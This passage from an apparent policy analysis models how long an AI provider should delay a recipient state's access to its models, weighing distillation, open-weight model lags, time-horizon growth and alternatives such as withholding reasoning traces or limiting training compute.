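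The supply lag needed depends on how closely the student matches its teacher, which is uncertain. If reinforcement learning lets the student match its teacher, $m$ is zero and the 18-month target needs a supply lag of 15 months. If the student ends up 6 months behind its teacher, 9 months is enough. A cautious provider would plan for the better student, so honest recipients would wait 15 months even if 9 would have been enough.

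### The limit set by open-weight models

A state can also download an open-weight model. It hasn't built that model, but it can run and modify it indefinitely, so for this purpose the model counts towards the domestic lag. If the best open-weight model is $O$ months behind the provider's best, the formula becomes

$$D = \min(H,\; L + d + m,\; O)$$

The table gives the state's domestic lag in months for different supply lags, with the other values as before.

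| Supply lag | No open-weight models | Open models 4 months behind | Open models 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 12 | 18 | 4 | 9 |
| 18 | 24 | 4 | 9 |

With open models 4 months behind, the supply lag makes no difference to the provider's lead. Even a state that got the provider's newest model on the day it was finished would need 3 months to train a student, and that student would be 6 months behind, so the state could download a better model than the one it trained. Doubling the supply lag from 6 months to 12 would withhold access without protecting the lead.

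A state would probably combine the two routes by fine-tuning an open-weight model on the supplied model's answers. This could reduce $m$, perhaps to zero. But training would still take 3 months, so the result would beat the best open model only if the supply lag were less than one month.

Most recent estimates put $O$ at about three or four months for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. That lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and has grown by a day every day since. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so $O$ is closer to six months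 for a recipient that refuses to run Chinese models.

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The supply lag and $O$ are both measured from the provider's best model, released or not. If that model is two months ahead of the provider's public model, $O$ is five months instead of three.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. It found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up around August 2027, and no supply lag would protect anything. That seems unlikely, since Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla also describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction and, as Tom's Hardware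 points out, advocates for open models.

The lag is longer in some subjects. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. A test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, showed a lag of about 7 months. The cyber gap may be closing, since UK AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models.

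The measured lag also depends on the type of test. Across 17 benchmarks, the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't prepare for questions they have never seen, so the private results may be a better guide to ordinary work. If the true figure is 9 months, the last column of the table applies. A supply lag of 3 months would then protect the lead better than none, but 12 months would do no better than 3.

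### Could the provider push open models further behind?

A provider could try to increase $O$ instead of $L$. Its government could stop its own companies from publishing weights, but that wouldn't affect Moonshot or Z.ai. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. An agreement could also ban the recipient from using strong open models, but the ban would be difficult to enforce against every company and student with a server, and it would make the offer much worse.

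Delaying the public release of new models might do more to limit distillation than a delay for one recipient state, because the developers of leading open models have allegedly trained on closed ones. Epoch AI notes that companies with the most compute could keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers, which would make it harder for others to keep up through distillation.

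The technology blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of China's leading laboratories in 2026, expects the benefit to be temporary. It argues that China still lacks good suppliers of expert-written training data, but that they would appear if distillation became impossible, because starting them is much easier than making advanced chips. It adds that laboratories inside large technology companies have plenty of data from their other businesses. Anthropic's later accusations against Alibaba and Xiaomi weaken this last point, but the general argument is reasonable. A delayed release would probably set open models back by some months, and by less once the developers had adapted.

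### Why a month of lag doesn't stay the same size

A six-month lag is a larger gap in ability when AI improves faster. One way to measure this is the "50% time horizon" used by METR, a research group that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every $\tau$ months, a lag of $x$ months makes the older model's horizon shorter by a factor of

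$$2^{x/\tau}$$

Mozilla puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If horizons double every 5.5 months, a model 4.4 months behind would have a horizon shorter by a factor of 1.74, or about 7 hours. The table applies the same formula to longer lags and faster progress, from the same 12-hour starting point. The four-month doubling time comes from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and the two-month one is hypothetical.

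| Doubling time | Model 6 months older | Model 12 months older |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 5.6 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 4 months | 4.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 2 months | 1.5 hours | 11 minutes |

Progress may already be speeding up. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models had become better at building their successors (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If so, a state that accepted a 12-month lag in 2025 would have a much worse deal by 2027 than it expected.

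Faster progress also changes the calculation for the provider. The recipient loses more ground during the 3 months of training, because the provider's models improve further in that time. But the shortfall from imperfect copying becomes smaller when measured in months. If the student's horizon is shorter than its teacher's by a factor of 1.46, the shortfall is 3 months of progress when the doubling time is 5.5 months, but only 2.2 months when it is 4. Without open models, the domestic lag in the worked example would fall from 12 months to about 11, while the gap between the state's horizon and the provider's would widen from a factor of 4.5 to a factor of 7. Under an agreement that set its target only in months, this would count as a loss of protection even though the gap in ability had grown.

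Providers would do better to set the lag as a gap in ability and convert it to months at each review. If the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, a 6-month lag roughly halves the supplied model's horizon. If it doubles every 4 months, a 4.4-month lag has the same effect, so the provider could shorten the lag without losing any of its advantage.

### The case for a longer lag

Despite the limit set by open models, supplying an older model has some advantages. The provider doesn't have to read the recipient's traffic or decide which requests are suspicious, so it makes no false accusations. A longer lag works equally well when the recipient distills from an archive of ordinary answers, and it limits the supplied model's usefulness for AI research.

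A delay could also give the provider time to find dangerous uses of a new model before a foreign government has it. An older model isn't necessarily safe, though. GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, but in October, according to Epoch AI, it turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

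The argument for a longer lag would be much stronger if companies stopped publishing good open-weight models. The first column of the lag table would then apply, and each extra month of supply lag would protect the lead, up to 18 months. A provider that thought this likely might want a right to lengthen the lag later, even if it had no reason to at the start.

### The case against

The recipient will compare the supplied model with what it could have otherwise. Measured only by age, the deal gives it an advantage of

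$$\min(H,\, O) - L$$

Without open models, a 6-month supply lag is worth 24 − 6 = 18 months to the state in the worked example, and a 12-month lag is worth 12. If open models are four months behind the frontier, the values drop to 4 − 6 = −2 and 4 − 12 = −8 months, so the state would give up frontier development in exchange for a model worse than one it could download.

Some states might still accept. A hosted service saves them the trouble of running a model, and Mozilla's developer survey found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap it attributes to poor tooling. Running costs were the most common complaint about open models, at 27%. Cheap hosting and good support could make up for a slightly older model, but probably not for one eight months worse.

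A long lag weakens the threat of suspension, because the recipient would lose less if the provider cut it off. By the same formula, a recipient would lose three months of progress at a supply lag of one month. At six months, it would lose the hosting and support, but the replacement model would be better than the supplied one.

Lengthening the lag also makes some kinds of cheating more attractive. Without open models, buying transcripts of the provider's newest model could cut a recipient's domestic lag by up to 6 months when the supply lag is 6 months, and by up to 12 months when it is 12.

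*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) presents an economic model in which an established company sells access to its AI model and a rival chooses how many of the outputs to train on. When the price of access is low, raising it makes the rival distil more. Above a certain threshold, further rises make the rival distil less and compete with a cheaper, weaker product. The economic model covers companies competing for customers and doesn't include a supply lag, so it can't be used to predict how a state would react to a longer one. But it is a good reason not to assume that making access less valuable always reduces distillation.

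Finally, a longer lag would do the most harm to honest recipients, which have closed their laboratories and rely on the supplied model, as the provider wanted. Lengthening the lag from 6 months to 12 would cut the time horizon of the model their engineers use by more than half, even at the slowest doubling time in the table. A state that was secretly fine-tuning a recent open model would avoid part of this loss because it would have a better model to fall back on.

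### What holding back cost in 2026

Providers held models back in several ways in 2026. None did so to manage a supply agreement, but their decisions give some idea of the drawbacks of a delay and what it protects.

In the lag model, the three-week suspension of foreign access to Fable 5 in June adds at most 0.7 months to $L$. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on about 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so foreign users had access for only about two and a half weeks before K3's release. If the White House is right that Moonshot distilled Fable for K3, that was long enough. The short suspension gave little protection and gave allies a reason to distrust the supply.

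In November, Anthropic disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead.

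The loss in capability may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) published estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. This is compatible with the company giving up six weeks of one training run, because research continued in the meantime.

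Delaying development and delaying access have opposite effects on the lag. If a provider stops improving its models for six weeks while open-weight developers continue, $O$ shrinks by up to 1.4 months. If the provider keeps developing but withholds the new model from customers, it keeps its lead but loses revenue. That loss can be serious, because American companies are only a few months apart and a customer refused one model can soon buy a rival's. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gives no figure. Withholding a model from one recipient state would cost far less than withholding it from everyone, unless the state went to another provider.

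The same essay proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Even a 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying, would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively if Anthropic kept the rule throughout. These effects are much larger than the effect of the postponed training run, because the wait applies again to each new model and blocks the use that speeds up progress most.

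A supply agreement could copy this idea by letting the recipient's hospitals and tax offices use a new model at once while its AI developers wait a few months longer. A provider would struggle to tell AI research from other programming, so some researchers would evade the rule. Even so, the rule would burden ordinary users much less than a longer lag for the whole country.

Parrack argues that the US can safely slow down because its main advantage over China is computing power rather than a few months of research, and because AI will turn compute into research speed more effectively as it improves. If this is right, a provider's lead over a recipient is also safer than the difference in months suggests, as long as the recipient doesn't get the chips. Anthropic seems to agree that chips matter. When it called for a longer American lead in July and complained of distillation, it asked for tighter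 export controls (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

### Alternatives to a longer lag

In the lag model, a month added to $d$ or $m$ protects the provider as much as a month added to $L$, and lawful users still get the newer model. The table compares some options in the worked example, without open-weight models. Their effects on $d$ and $m$ are assumptions.

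| Measure | Domestic lag | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | – |
| Lengthen the supply lag from 6 to 12 months | 18 months | All lawful users |
| Withhold reasoning traces, so that $m$ rises from 3 to 5 | 14 months | Courts, auditors and researchers |
| Exclude a subject, such as hacking | Up to 24 months in that subject, 12 in others | Specialists in that subject |
| Limit training computers, so that $d$ rises from 3 to 11 | 20 months | The recipient's AI developers |
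| Shorten the supply lag to 3 months as a reward | 9 months | The provider |

Withholding reasoning traces is the least burdensome of these options for most people, and commercial providers already do it. If the assumed effect is right, it would let providers meet the 18-month target with a supply lag of 10 months instead of 12.

Excluding a subject makes sense where open models are furthest behind and the renounced capability is specific. For hacking, though, open models limit the domestic lag to 6 or 7 months, much less than the 24 months in the table. The recipient's own models would also gain some ability from the supplied model's harmless answers, as Kaunismaa and colleagues found. And a recipient that couldn't use the supplied model for security work would be worse at defending its own networks. The provider could let accredited defenders use the model for security work and keep a longer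 lag for everyone else.

Limits on training computers can slow a state considerably. Suppose that reinforcement learning and testing take 2 million chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish in 83 days, while 250 would need 333 days. The limit would also slow a state's progress after a breakout, because the state could run a downloaded model but couldn't improve it quickly. None of the other measures in the table does this. To slow American companies, Lifland also prefers caps on the compute used for AI research to rules that block models at certain levels of ability. However, a recipient would depend on the provider's computers for much of its AI service, and would need strong guarantees that the service would continue.

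Sen and colleagues suggest that an established company that can't detect distillation could instead distil its own model and sell the cheaper version, which would leave a rival with little to gain. A provider could likewise give the recipient the weights of a small, older model to keep. If the recipient could reach a 12-month lag by distilling anyway, a model 12 months behind would give away little, and the state would no longer need to distil for fear of losing access. Open-weight models already protect against that loss, but a government might prefer a model with official support and no connection to China.

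The provider could also permit some distillation. Interconnected suggests that letting a competitor distil may help keep that competitor behind, but concedes that good engineers can still learn to outdo the company they copied. If a recipient state distilled under licence, the provider could at least see it happening, whereas a ban might drive the same engineers to work in secret.

### A shorter lag as a reward

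If open models are four months behind, the provider loses very little protection by shortening the lag. Suppose the provider cuts a recipient's supply lag from 3 months to 1 after two years of successful inspections. A distilled student would then be 7 months behind, still worse than an open model the recipient could download. The supplied model would be 3 months ahead of any open model, so the recipient would have more to lose by breaking its promise.

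The inspections would have to be good, or the provider would be rewarding states that hid their violations well. Shortening the lag also carries some risk in subjects where open models are weaker. In a field where they are 9 months behind, cutting the supply lag to 1 month would let a distiller get to 7 months behind, a loss of 2 months of protection. The provider could keep the 3-month lag for that field alone.

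Open-weight models might also fall behind later, so the agreement shouldn't fix one lag for a decade. Within the model, the supply lag never needs to be longer than

$$L^{*} = \max(0,\; O - d - m)$$

because beyond this point the recipient would do at least as well by downloading a model as by distilling the supplied one. With $d$ and $m$ at 3 months each, $L^{*}$ is zero when open models are 4 months behind, 3 months when they are 9 behind, and 12 months only when they are 18 behind. An agreement could have an independent body measure $O$ on private tests every six months and adjust the lag, with an upper limit known in advance. The same body could check that the supplied model was still better than the best open one. If it fell behind, the provider would have to send a newer model or release the recipient from its promise.
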